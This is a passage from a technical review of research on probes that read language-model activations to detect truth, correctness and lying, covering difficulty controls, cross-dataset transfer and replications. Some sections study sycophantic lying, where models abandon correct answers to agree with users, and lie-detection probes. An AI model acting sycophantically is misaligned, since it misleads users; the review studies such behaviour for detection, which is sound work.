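Researchers can hold difficulty fixed by sampling several answers to each question and comparing right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. They can learn almost nothing about these pairs from an ordinary AUROC, because it also compares answers to different questions. With 1,000 questions and two right and two wrong answers to each, only 4,000 of the 4 million right–wrong pairs share a question.

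*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) describes a strict version of this test for diffusion language models. The method subtracts each problem's average activation before fitting the probe, so the probe can't learn what distinguishes one problem from another. It then calculates AUROC separately for each problem with both right and wrong answers, and averages the results.

Kirin compared answers to the same question from Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The questions were logic puzzles in which the model had to use a few facts and rules to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each puzzle and probed only the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, excluding answers in which the model had already stated a conclusion by then.

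On the first 599 puzzles, which needed proofs of two to four steps, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities. But proof length and prompt length alone gave 0.686. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new puzzles, all with proofs of three or four steps, and added six question features to the comparison.

| Predictor | AUROC on the new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
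| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Activations | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The activations seem to add 0.153 over token probabilities alone. Once the question features are included, they add only 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin cautions that this doesn't measure how much of the probe's information is about difficulty. The activations could contain the same facts about the question along with others.

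Comparing answers to the same question, which holds difficulty fixed, shows more clearly that a substantial signal remains on this task. In 73 pairs not seen in training, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features. The figure was 71% in a larger set of 237 pairs that included questions from the training set, with every pair scored by a probe that hadn't seen the question.

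Much of that signal seems to reflect how early an answer states its conclusion. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. A simple classifier given only the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so the signal is also present in the text.

A probe that detects haste should transfer only to tasks where hasty answers are more often wrong. Kirin didn't test transfer between tasks, but it trained a separate probe on GSM8K, where right and wrong answers stated a conclusion at nearly the same point. That probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly. On the logic puzzles with a second version of the model, the figure was 57% of 102 pairs. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, since both intervals included 50%. The 74% is therefore good evidence that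 a probe can detect more than difficulty, but not that probes usually do.

A rougher control is possible when each question has only one answer. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) groups questions by how many of three other models solved them, then compares right and wrong answers only within each group. Across nine benchmarks and four models, the average AUROC after this control was 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.78 and 0.79 for two other confidence estimates. None of these was a probe, but the same calculation would work for a transfer matrix. Some differences in difficulty would remain, because a question that most models answer correctly can still be hard for one of them.

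### Statements that take more steps to check

Poulis and colleagues designed the nine datasets described earlier so that the number of steps varies within each subject. The table's last column gives, for each task, the share of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at layer 25 that lies along the truth direction learned from that task.

| Task | Example | Share along the truth direction |
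|---|---|---|
| One fact | Boston is in the United States | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | Boston is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| Count, two cities | Exactly 2 are in France: Paris, Marseille | 3.3% |
| Count, five cities | Exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany | 1.1% |
| Double count, six cities | Exactly 2 of six are in Germany and 1 in Greece | 1.1% |
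| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

Probes trained and tested on the same task were almost perfect on the first four tasks, but the AUROC fell to about 0.8 on the five-city count. A probe can still work when truthfulness accounts for only a small share of the variation, since probes did well on arithmetic with one operation. But small errors in the probe's direction then matter more, because they make it pick up a lot of unrelated variation.

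Probes transferred poorly from easy tasks to hard ones. Probes trained on single facts worked on negated and paired facts in the later layers, but not on any of the counting tasks. The two-city count is the most informative failure because a probe trained on that task was nearly perfect. The activations contained the information needed to separate true from false, so the single-fact probe must have used the wrong direction.

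Training on a harder task didn't make probes transfer well to still harder ones. A probe trained on the two-city count scored about 0.6 on the five-city count. A probe trained on the five-city count itself scored only about 0.8, so roughly half of the drop from near 1.0 to 0.6 comes from the five-city count being harder to classify, and the other half comes from the two-city probe using the wrong direction for that task. In arithmetic, probes trained on one operation did worse on two operations and worse still on three, and a probe trained on two operations scored about 0.65 on three.

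A counting task's own probe score dropped when the list grew from two cities to three, but adding a fourth and fifth city made little further difference. List length therefore doesn't seem to explain the trouble with counting. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the named country, much as it would check a pair of facts, but with three it may have to count.

Probes sometimes transferred better from hard tasks to easy ones. When the prompt asked the model to judge the statement, probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to the three simplest factual tasks, but transfer to the harder factual tasks stayed low. This matches the simulated brain scans, where classifiers transferred better from noisy data to clean data than the reverse. Truth accounts for so much of the variation in simple facts that even an imprecise direction may separate true statements from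 false ones.

But training a probe on a harder task doesn't reliably improve transfer. Without the instruction, arithmetic probes transferred less well to simple facts, and good transfer was mostly confined to the three simplest factual tasks. The number of steps may also not be what caused the failures. Small models often miscount, so some probes may have failed because the model had worked out the wrong answer. Poulis and colleagues left the link between their results and the models' own performance for future work.

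### School problems and olympiad problems

A large difference in success rate doesn't necessarily prevent transfer between two sets of maths problems. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between GSM8K's school problems and OlympiadBench's competition problems. Phi-3-mini solved 87% of GSM8K and 16% of OlympiadBench, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88% and 43%.

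Davidov and colleagues' probe was a small neural network that read the last layer at every token of the model's reasoning and estimated the chance that the final answer would be right. If the estimate fell below a cut-off, the model stopped without answering. They measured selective accuracy, the share of finished answers that were correct.

The probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as the probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. The gap was slightly larger in the other direction. Both transferred probes beat every alternative that Davidov and colleagues tried, including probes that were trained on the target dataset but read only the question. The transferred probes therefore detected more than the difficulty that could be judged before the model began its answer. They could still have been detecting difficulty that became apparent during the answer, for example through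 longer or more hesitant reasoning, because the test didn't compare answers to the same problem.

The small asymmetry is hard to interpret because selective accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the success rate. Phi-3 starts at 87% on GSM8K, so stopping 10% of its answers can raise accuracy on the rest to at most 97%. On OlympiadBench, stopping 10% can raise it from 16% to at most 18%. The same gap therefore means different things on the two datasets. Reporting the AUROC at matched points in the reasoning would allow a fairer comparison.

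The same dataset can also differ in difficulty between studies. The models in *No Answer Needed* solved only 11% to 44% of GSM8K, perhaps because the prompts didn't ask them to reason step by step. An average GSM8K question was hard for those models but easy for Davidov and colleagues' models, so a transfer score for GSM8K in one study may not apply to the other.

### Difficulty and the asymmetry between TriviaQA and Math

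Difficulty could explain part of the asymmetry that Orgad and colleagues found between TriviaQA and Math, but there is no direct evidence that it does. A difference in success rate probably doesn't explain it, since probes transferred well between GSM8K and OlympiadBench. The number of steps is also unlikely to explain the poor scores on Math, because Orgad and colleagues let the models write freely before giving an answer, and a probe trained on Math easily separated right answers from wrong ones.

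The spread of difficulty is a more plausible explanation. The table compares how well each dataset's own probe predicts correctness from the end of the question and from the last token of the answer.

| Model | TriviaQA, question | TriviaQA, answer | Math, question | Math, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
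| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

In the two instruction-tuned models, a probe can get about three-quarters or more of its above-chance performance on TriviaQA from the question alone, but only about half on Math. A probe trained on TriviaQA may therefore rely more on the question's difficulty, and one trained on Math more on the answer. If the features that mark a hard trivia question also vary among maths problems, but for unrelated reasons, probes should transfer better from Math to TriviaQA than in the other direction, as they did from B to A in the earlier example.

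In the original models, the question accounts for a similar share on both datasets, so this explanation predicts a weaker asymmetry in those models. Orgad and colleagues published matrices for all four models, which would allow a first check of this prediction. The check would not be conclusive, because a probe on the answer token may use different information from a probe on the question.

The missing control is a transfer test that compares answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues used probes to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question, on both Math and TriviaQA. Each dataset's own probe improved accuracy, so these probes detect something besides question difficulty. Researchers could now swap the probes, using the TriviaQA probe to rank the answers to each maths problem and the Math probe to rank the answers to each trivia question. If the asymmetry disappeared, differences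 in difficulty would be the likely cause. If it remained, the explanation would have to lie in how the probes respond to the answers themselves. The test would cover only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it would leave out errors that the model makes every time.

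## Whether training on many datasets finds a common truth direction

A probe trained on a single dataset can't separate a truth feature from a cue that predicts the same label there, so it will usually use both. If a model represents truth along one direction in every dataset, training on several should help to isolate it, because a cue that predicts the label in one dataset often doesn't in the others. Poor transfer between pairs of datasets therefore doesn't rule out a common direction.

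### Including the target and leaving it out

Researchers look for a common direction in two ways. Some fit one probe on all the datasets, including the target, and test it on new examples from each. If the probe works on all of them, one direction can serve every dataset. Others fit the probe on every dataset except the target, then test it on the target. Success there shows that the other datasets are enough to find a direction that works on the target.

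Extending the earlier example of a truth feature and a noisy cue shows why the difference matters. Suppose seven datasets of equal size each have their own cue, which separates true statements from false ones by 4, with a variance of 1. In the first case, all seven datasets also share a truth feature that separates them by 2, and each cue is noise with a variance of 25 in the other six datasets. In the second case, the datasets share no truth feature, and each cue has a variance of 1 in all seven datasets. The table gives the AUROC on one target dataset when each probe has the best weights for its pooled training data.

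| Trained on | Shared feature and local cues | Local cues only |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| One other dataset | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| All seven datasets | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| The other six datasets | 0.92 | 0.50 |

A probe trained on all seven datasets does well on each of them whether or not they share a truth direction. If they don't share one, the probe adds up seven unrelated cues, which works because each cue adds only a little noise on the other datasets. Only testing the probe on a dataset left out of its training can distinguish the two cases.

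A probe's failure on a target dataset is harder to interpret when the target was left out of training, because the training datasets may all share a cue that the target lacks or reverses. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were trained on affirmative sentences about several subjects and still failed on negated ones.

### Joint probes for truth and lying

Ying and colleagues included the target in their joint training. They built datasets for five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 claims for each of the first four types. It made the false versions with edits such as adding "not", changing a number or swapping in a wrong name. The ethical data came from an existing dataset, with the model's reply stating whether an action was wrong.

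They also tested two unusual kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and technology questions from MMLU, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model dropped its first answer for the user's. In the matching honest example, the same user favoured the model's first answer and the model kept it. The second kind came from the dataset described earlier, which inverts the user's expectations so that true statements count as lies.

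In Llama 3.3 70B, each probe scored above 0.95 on the dataset it was trained on. Probes trained on the five types of truth transferred well to one another's datasets and to some of the three existing deception tests, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two unusual kinds of lying. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. The probe trained on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and the one trained on inverted expectations scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements.

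A probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on just one. Ying and colleagues concluded that general truth directions exist and that training on one dataset had failed to find them.

But the joint probe can't have found a direction for literal truth. A probe that ranked every statement by literal truth would score close to 1 on ordinary statements and close to 0 on inverted expectations, where the labels are reversed. To do well on both, the joint probe must either use a feature whose relation to truth changes with the prompt or combine separate features for the two datasets. Ying and colleagues don't report training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out, which would help distinguish these two possibilities.

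Azizian and colleagues got a similar result when the training data included the target dataset, but they drew the opposite conclusion about a common direction. Their probe trained on all seven question sets performed only slightly worse than each dataset's own probe, and so did a probe made by adding the weights of the seven separate probes. They took this as a sign that the seven directions were nearly orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere when added.

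But directions that overlap because they share a truth feature would reinforce one another. In the example above, if every cue had a variance of 1 in every dataset, adding the seven probes would give exactly the same direction as joint training, with or without a shared truth feature. The match between the two methods is therefore not evidence for or against a common direction.

### A spectrum from general to specific directions

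Ying and colleagues propose that a model has many truth directions, some of which work on every dataset, some on a few and some on only one. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. On this view, a probe trained on one dataset combines general and narrow directions, and how well it transfers depends on the mix.

To find directions that work across datasets, researchers in one study trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, repeating this several times. The first few directions worked well across datasets. The very first one's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test about insider trading. To find directions specific to one dataset, the researchers removed these directions and others shared by smaller groups of datasets, then trained probes on one dataset at a time. Most of these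 probes did well on their own dataset but stayed near chance on the rest.

This is good evidence that some truth directions are specific to certain datasets, but weaker evidence that others are general, because each general direction came from training on every dataset and could be a sum of directions specific to individual datasets.

To look for directions shared by some datasets but not all, Ying and colleagues removed everything that linearly predicted truth in one dataset, then retrained the probes for the others. The retrained probes still did nearly perfectly on their own datasets, but each now transferred to some datasets and failed on others. They then fitted a simple model to the probes' scores, in which any group of datasets could share a set of directions. The model assigned the most weight to directions shared by three to six datasets, not to a direction shared by all.

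That result counts somewhat against the claim that pairwise transfer fails because probes miss a general direction. If most sharing is partial, two datasets may have little in common, and joint training may succeed by combining several partly shared directions. The fit is only a rough guide, though, because it assumes that each shared set of directions adds a fixed amount to the AUROC. A real AUROC flattens out near 1 and falls when a probe picks up noise.

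An experiment on the model's answers also suggests that the general direction may be a mixture. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along various truth directions while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect what the model says. However, the effects are small, and the questions tested only facts, whereas the general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more.

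### Early tests with the target left out

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, trained probes on 41 of them and tested on the other eight, which covered three tasks: answering questions from memory, summarising news and completing a text. Most of the wrong answers came from the wrong options in multiple-choice questions or from another language model asked to write convincing falsehoods, rather than from the probed model's own mistakes.

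The table gives the probes' average accuracy on the eight test datasets in Llama-2-7B-chat. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54% | 51% |
| 41 datasets, none from the target's task | 69% | 70% |
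| The same, plus other datasets from the target's task | 71% | 70% |
| All datasets, including the target | 79% | 72% |

Both probes, trained without any data from the target's task, beat asking the model whether the answer was correct, which scored 65%. Accuracy generally rose with more training tasks, but ten examples from each dataset did about as well as 800. In the stronger Mistral-7B, the difference-of-means probe reached 77%. Liu and colleagues saw these results as support for a universal truthfulness direction, though not proof of one.

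The results show that training on varied datasets helps, but the improvement over training on TruthfulQA alone probably overstates how much. Surface cues in TruthfulQA's answers make it an unusually poor single source. Some of the test labels also don't concern truth. For text completion, the "correct" answer is the more sensible ending to a story or description.

Including the target dataset in training hardly improved the difference-of-means probe, but it raised the logistic regression probe's accuracy by another 10 percentage points. Most of that gain came from a few datasets. On the XSum news summaries, accuracy rose from 64% to 90%, which suggests that the false summaries contain recognisable signs of how they were made. A classifier trained on only the text could test this.

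More data doesn't help if all of it contains the same misleading cue. Von Klinski and colleagues say the eight lie-detection probes they tested differ mainly in the make-up of their training data. Even the probe with the largest training set, 129,776 responses, failed on at least one dataset.

### Six question sets and a new target

Azizian and colleagues also trained a linear probe on six of their seven question sets and tested it on the seventh. For every held-out set, this probe scored well below one trained on that set. The researchers also tried a more flexible probe, made of 16 small neural networks and a gate that learned which ones to use for each input. It only matched the linear probe trained on the same six sets, even when they chose its settings using scores from the held-out set.

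They then searched combinations of the other six probes for the target's direction. Even the best combination, which they chose using labels from the target, performed worse than the target's own probe. They called this direct evidence that the target's direction lies outside the space covered by the other six.

This test could fail even if all seven datasets shared a truth feature. In the first case of the example above, the best combination of the six other probes scores 0.63, but a new probe trained on the same six datasets scores 0.92. Each of the six probes gives a large weight to its own local cue, and combining them doesn't remove enough of the noise this adds. The failure of the probe trained on the pooled examples is therefore stronger evidence against a common direction.

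The failure would also affect a deployed detector. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep a probe from accepting more than 30% of the wrong answers in an unseen dataset. With the ordinary cut-off, it accepted 34% on average but more than 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method they tried accepted only 9% of wrong answers, but also only 24% of right ones.

### A case where leaving the target out works

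*The Confidence Manifold* reports much better results for probes trained without the target dataset. It uses four datasets that supply right and wrong answers or claims: TruthfulQA, SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, a set of claims to verify. For each target, it compares a probe trained on the other three datasets with one trained on TruthfulQA alone.

The table gives the average AUROC on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. The last column is for probes trained on the target dataset itself. Its results come from a separate analysis with slightly different settings, so the comparison with them is approximate.

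| Model | TruthfulQA only | Three other datasets | The target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 | 0.912 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.901 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.621 | 0.729 | 0.870 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.728 |

On SciQ and CommonsenseQA, the gains over the TruthfulQA probe were 0.42 and 0.33 in Mistral-7B, and 0.31 and 0.28 in Qwen2-7B. The three GPT-2 models gained little. They were the only models tested with fewer than a billion parameters and the only ones without instruction tuning, so either difference could be the reason.

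Some of Mistral's gain comes from correcting a reversed ranking, since its TruthfulQA probe scored below 0.5. The baseline also makes it hard to attribute the gain to the variety of training datasets. A probe trained on SciQ alone might do well on CommonsenseQA, because both consist of short questions with supplied answers. Adding one similar dataset could then produce most of the gain. Comparing the joint probe with the best single-dataset probe for each target would show how much the mixture adds.

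*The Confidence Manifold* leaves a fifth dataset, HaluEval, out of these averages because its format is so different. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98. Answer length may partly explain the gap, because longer answers are more likely to be true in one dataset and less likely to be true in the other. A target dataset that reverses a cue in this way would have been a harder test of whether joint training finds truth.

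### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. *The Confidence Manifold* measures the improvement over a probe trained on TruthfulQA, whereas Azizian and colleagues measure the shortfall from a probe trained on the target dataset. Mistral-7B's score of 0.806 is a gain of 0.41 by the first measure and a shortfall of about 0.11 by the second. The probes trained by Liu and colleagues likewise did much better than a single-source probe and clearly worse than one trained on the target dataset.

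Much of the remaining difference may come from which answers were labelled. Azizian and colleagues labelled answers that the model had produced, while the two studies with better results mostly supplied the answers. A model can often classify a supplied wrong answer as false. In *The Confidence Manifold*, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. The common direction on these datasets could therefore represent the model's own true-or-false classification, or just the plausibility it assigns to the answer. That signal is probably weaker for the model's own mistakes, because it has already selected those answers over the alternatives.

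The studies also use different tasks. The four datasets in *The Confidence Manifold* all test general knowledge or common sense, so each test dataset has a fairly similar training dataset. Azizian and colleagues included biology and mathematics. When they held out the biology questions for testing, no similar dataset remained for training. But they also found substantial drops on the general-knowledge datasets, which did have similar training datasets, so task similarity can't be the whole explanation.

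Differences between models probably matter less, at least above a billion parameters. Both studies used a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters, though from different generations. The choice of layer doesn't seem decisive either. Azizian and colleagues give their main results for the last of 28 layers in Qwen 2.5 7B, but they got similar results at layer 21, and *The Confidence Manifold* used layer 20 for Qwen2-7B. Poulis and colleagues found that transfer varied a lot by layer, though, so a more thorough check would cover every layer.

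The number of dimensions the probes use could matter more. *The Confidence Manifold* first reduces the activations to the five dimensions most closely related to the training labels. In Qwen2-7B, this alone raised transfer from TruthfulQA to SciQ from 0.50 to 0.64, and to CommonsenseQA from 0.47 to 0.61. Azizian and colleagues used all 3,584 dimensions, which made it easier for their probes to fit cues specific to particular datasets.

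Researchers could test these explanations with the same seven question sets. They could train and test probes on the model's own answers, then on supplied right and wrong answers to the same questions, leaving out each dataset in turn. If probes transferred well only with the supplied answers, the labels would be the main cause. Repeating both tests with five dimensions would show how much the reduction in dimensions contributes.

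### Sycophancy and lying

According to Ying and colleagues, probes transfer poorly to sycophantic lies partly because of post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, a similar drop appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights much more strongly, so the drop depends partly on how they trained the probes.

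In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that sycophancy and lying share much more than these scores suggest. Pandey trained a sycophancy probe on prompts in which a user answers a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?", labeling each prompt by whether the user was wrong. Pandey then tested whether the probe could detect false statements about other facts. It scored 0.83 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.84 in Mistral-7B and 0.85 in Qwen3-8B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

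But the two tasks' probe weights were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.1. Pandey attributes this to each probe fitting features of its own task as well as a subspace, or small set of directions, that the two tasks share. Difference-of-means directions for the two tasks were much closer, with cosines between 0.44 and 0.73 across six models.

It isn't clear whether the score of 0.83 depends on isolating that subspace. Pandey attributes it to transfer within the shared subspace, but describes the method in detail as an ordinary logistic regression on the full activations. If that description is right, this may be another case of good transfer despite a low ordinary cosine, which the Mahalanobis cosine could explain.

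The 0.83 doesn't contradict the lower scores Ying and colleagues found, because the labels are different. Pandey's probe detects that the user is wrong, whether or not the model then agrees. Ying and colleagues counted only cases in which the model gave in. The 70B model did so on 8.5% of questions, and more often when it had been less confident in its first answer, so its activations may contain a weaker sign of error in those cases. Ying and colleagues also used activations from the model's reply, whereas Pandey used the last token of the prompt.

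Pandey also trained two chat models to disagree with users who were wrong. The rate of sycophantic agreement fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. Transfer from sycophancy to lying hardly changed, going from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 at an earlier layer of Gemma. Training can therefore change how often a model agrees with users who are wrong without much affecting this transfer, though the much more extensive training of a chat model might still affect it. Pandey reports transfer only from sycophancy to lying, whereas the comparison of base and chat models used probes trained on ordinary statements and tested on sycophancy.

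## What replications on other models and datasets found

Results on other models and datasets have ranged from nearly complete transfer to reversed rankings. Differences in the models, the datasets and how researchers score transfer all contribute to that range.

### Eighteen datasets in one model

An early broad test, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, appeared in February 2024 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. It used one model, Llama-2-13b-chat, and 18 datasets from three earlier papers. Eight came from the paper that introduced contrast-consistent search, and some of these involve judging whether a review is favourable or what a news article is about. Five were multiple-choice sets on science, common sense and reading, from a paper on controlling models through their activations. The other five were Marks and Tegmark's sets of statements about cities, translations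 and numbers.

The author trained 1,440 probes, one for each combination of eight fitting methods, 18 training sets and ten layers. The methods included logistic regression, difference of means and contrast-consistent search. The author trained each probe on 400 questions and tested it on all 18 datasets. On most datasets, a probe counted as right if it scored the correct answer to a question above a wrong one. This comparison needs no cut-off score and holds question difficulty fixed.

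The author measured transfer by recovered accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy on the target dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset, capped at 100%. Of the probes from layer 13 onwards, 36% had an average recovered accuracy above 80%. The best was a difference-of-means probe from layer 21, which averaged 92.8%. It was trained on DBpedia, where the task is to identify the category of a short encyclopedia entry. The author saw these results as evidence that the model has a general notion of truth.

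Recovered accuracy makes transfer look better than it is because it includes the accuracy that guessing alone would achieve. If the best probe for a two-answer dataset scored 0.60, guessing would recover 83% of that score. A reader raised a similar objection, and the author replied that the best scores on each dataset had looked sensible, but the post doesn't list them all. The measure overstates transfer even when the best score is high. A probe whose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.72 recovers 80% of the accuracy but keeps only 55% of its lead over guessing.

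The datasets formed three clusters that matched the three papers they came from. Each paper had its own prompt style, so the clusters may reflect format as much as content. The datasets from the contrast-consistent search paper did best both as sources and as targets. The multiple-choice sets were better sources than Marks and Tegmark's statements but worse targets. The author tentatively attributed this to the prompt, because each multiple-choice text ended with a phrase about how plausible the answer was, which put the probed token well after the answer. Simple statements may also be easier targets because true and false ones lie further apart.

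One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, city facts joined by "and", was an exception. It was the best training set of all 18. Other probes also did well on it, which a low ceiling can't explain because the best probe for that dataset scored 99.3%. Samuel Marks suggested in a reply that the author had weakened the other sets by mixing in their opposites, such as negated city statements. Marks had found that adding negations usually made transfer to affirmative statements slightly worse in Llama-2-13B, as it does for the joint probe in the earlier worked example with negation. But the author hadn't mixed opposites into either the "and" facts or the "or" facts, and Marks said that the "or" facts had never transferred well.

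Marks also reported that probes seemed to transfer better in larger Llama 2 models, and recalled getting very different results from the 7-billion-parameter version. Marks suggested that small models represent surface features, mid-sized ones represent things like close association, and large ones represent truth more abstractly. However, the published scores for cities and negated cities were lower for the 70B model than for the 13B model, which doesn't fit a steady improvement with size.

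To check that the probes weren't just detecting likely text, the author tested them on TruthfulQA. Of the probes that recovered more than 80% of accuracy, 94.6% seemed to measure something besides likelihood. They may have been picking up the negation and hedging that mark many true answers in TruthfulQA, so the result is only limited evidence of a truth feature.

### Azaria and Mitchell's probes on harder falsehoods

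In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with the original statements, code and two models, Llama 2 7B and OPT 6.7B. They trained 20 neural-network probes at each of five layers. As in the original experiment, they trained each probe on statements about all but one subject and tested it on the subject left out.

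The replication closely matched the original results. Average probe accuracy in Llama was 0.828 at layer 16, the best layer, compared with 0.830 in the original. Probes were again more accurate in Llama than in OPT, and in middle layers than in the last layer. Asking the models to label the statements themselves, with a few examples in the prompt, gave an accuracy of only about 0.54.

Servedio and colleagues then made the false statements harder to spot. Azaria and Mitchell had replaced part of a true sentence with a random alternative, which produced falsehoods such as "The crocodile has a habitat of various." Servedio and colleagues instead used the model's perplexity to score every possible replacement and sampled from those about as likely as the truth or likelier, so the crocodile's habitat became "grassland/savanna". They also dropped any fact whose true version had a low probability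 under the model, on the assumption that the model hadn't learned it.

For their next dataset, the researchers had the model write the statements by answering each TriviaQA question ten times in full sentences. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was correct. They kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time, so the dataset has both true and false answers to the same question. For example, Llama wrote both that Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk and that it is made from cow's milk.

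The table gives each model's average accuracy at the layer that worked best on the original statements. The first three rows cover the five subjects that the original and harder versions share. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Tested on | Trained on | Llama 2 7B | OPT 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original statements | Original statements | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Harder falsehoods | Original statements | 0.74 | 0.65 |
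| Harder falsehoods | Harder falsehoods | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| The model's trivia answers | Its answers to other quizzes | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Most of the drop in accuracy on the harder falsehoods occurs because those statements are harder to classify, not because the probe learned the wrong direction. In Llama, the probe trained on the original statements lost about 0.09 in accuracy, but a probe trained on the harder falsehoods did only 0.02 better. In OPT, it did no better. However, the new dataset is less than a third the size of the original, so the accuracy of probes trained on it may understate how much information the activations contain. The drop also varies by subject. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.89 on cities and from 0.79 to 0.58 on animals.

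The poor transfer to trivia is weak evidence against shared directions, because even probes trained on the model's own trivia answers were close to chance. The same was true of statements that the models wrote in answer to TruthfulQA questions. Probes trained on those statements scored between 0.48 and 0.54, and probes trained on the original hand-built statements scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

Servedio and colleagues' probes may have scored lower because of how the researchers chose the questions. The model got each question right about half the time, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting easy questions or the model's overall uncertainty about a question. Orgad and colleagues' probes did much better on TriviaQA answers, but they could use differences between questions. Servedio and colleagues also used older models and showed them the answer without the question, so question difficulty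 may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

The original study's one test on model-written text also replicated. Probes scored an AUROC of 0.77 on 245 sentences that OPT had written as continuations of true statements, compared with 0.76 originally. Resetting the usual cut-off raised their accuracy from 0.64 to 0.73 but didn't help on the trivia answers. The claim that probes work across subjects therefore held up, as did some of the probes' performance on harder falsehoods. Azaria and Mitchell's more general suggestion that such probes can judge a model's own output did not hold up, and Levinstein and Herrmann's test on negated sentences had already given reason to doubt it.

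### Correctness probes in three small models

Kazei ran the same transfer test on Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B. The datasets were TriviaQA, PopQA (which asks about people and things of varying popularity) and ConfabQA (Kazei's own question set). Each probe used only the prompt, and Kazei counted refusals as incorrect.

ConfabQA has 143 questions about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts and 488 about events that Kazei classed as later than the models' training data. The obscure questions make it harder for a probe to succeed just by detecting recent events. A classifier given only the question's text could identify recent-event questions about 95% of the time.

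Kazei therefore compared each probe with four classifiers that did not use activations. The first used the question's words and word pairs. The second used simple measurements such as length, the year mentioned and the number of capitalised words. The third added the subject, and the fourth also added whether Kazei had classed the question as well known, obscure or recent. The table gives accuracy on ConfabQA.

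| Model | Always guessing "incorrect" | Best classifier without activations | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.4% | 91.8% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 68.1% | 88.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |

A classifier can get nearly all of each probe's improvement over guessing from the question alone. On questions from before the cutoff, Qwen's probe scored 3 points higher than the best classifier, a difference within the variation between test runs. On obscure questions, it scored 2.5 points lower.

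The models differed much more on the other two datasets. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, Llama's probe beat the best classifier by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, while Qwen's probe led by 4.4 and 9.6 points. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B has more parameters than the Llama model, but its probe led by only 5.8 points on PopQA.

Kazei measured transfer by how much better each probe did than always guessing the target dataset's more common label. The table shows the average of three scores within datasets and the average of six scores between them. A negative share means the transferred probes did worse on average than this baseline.

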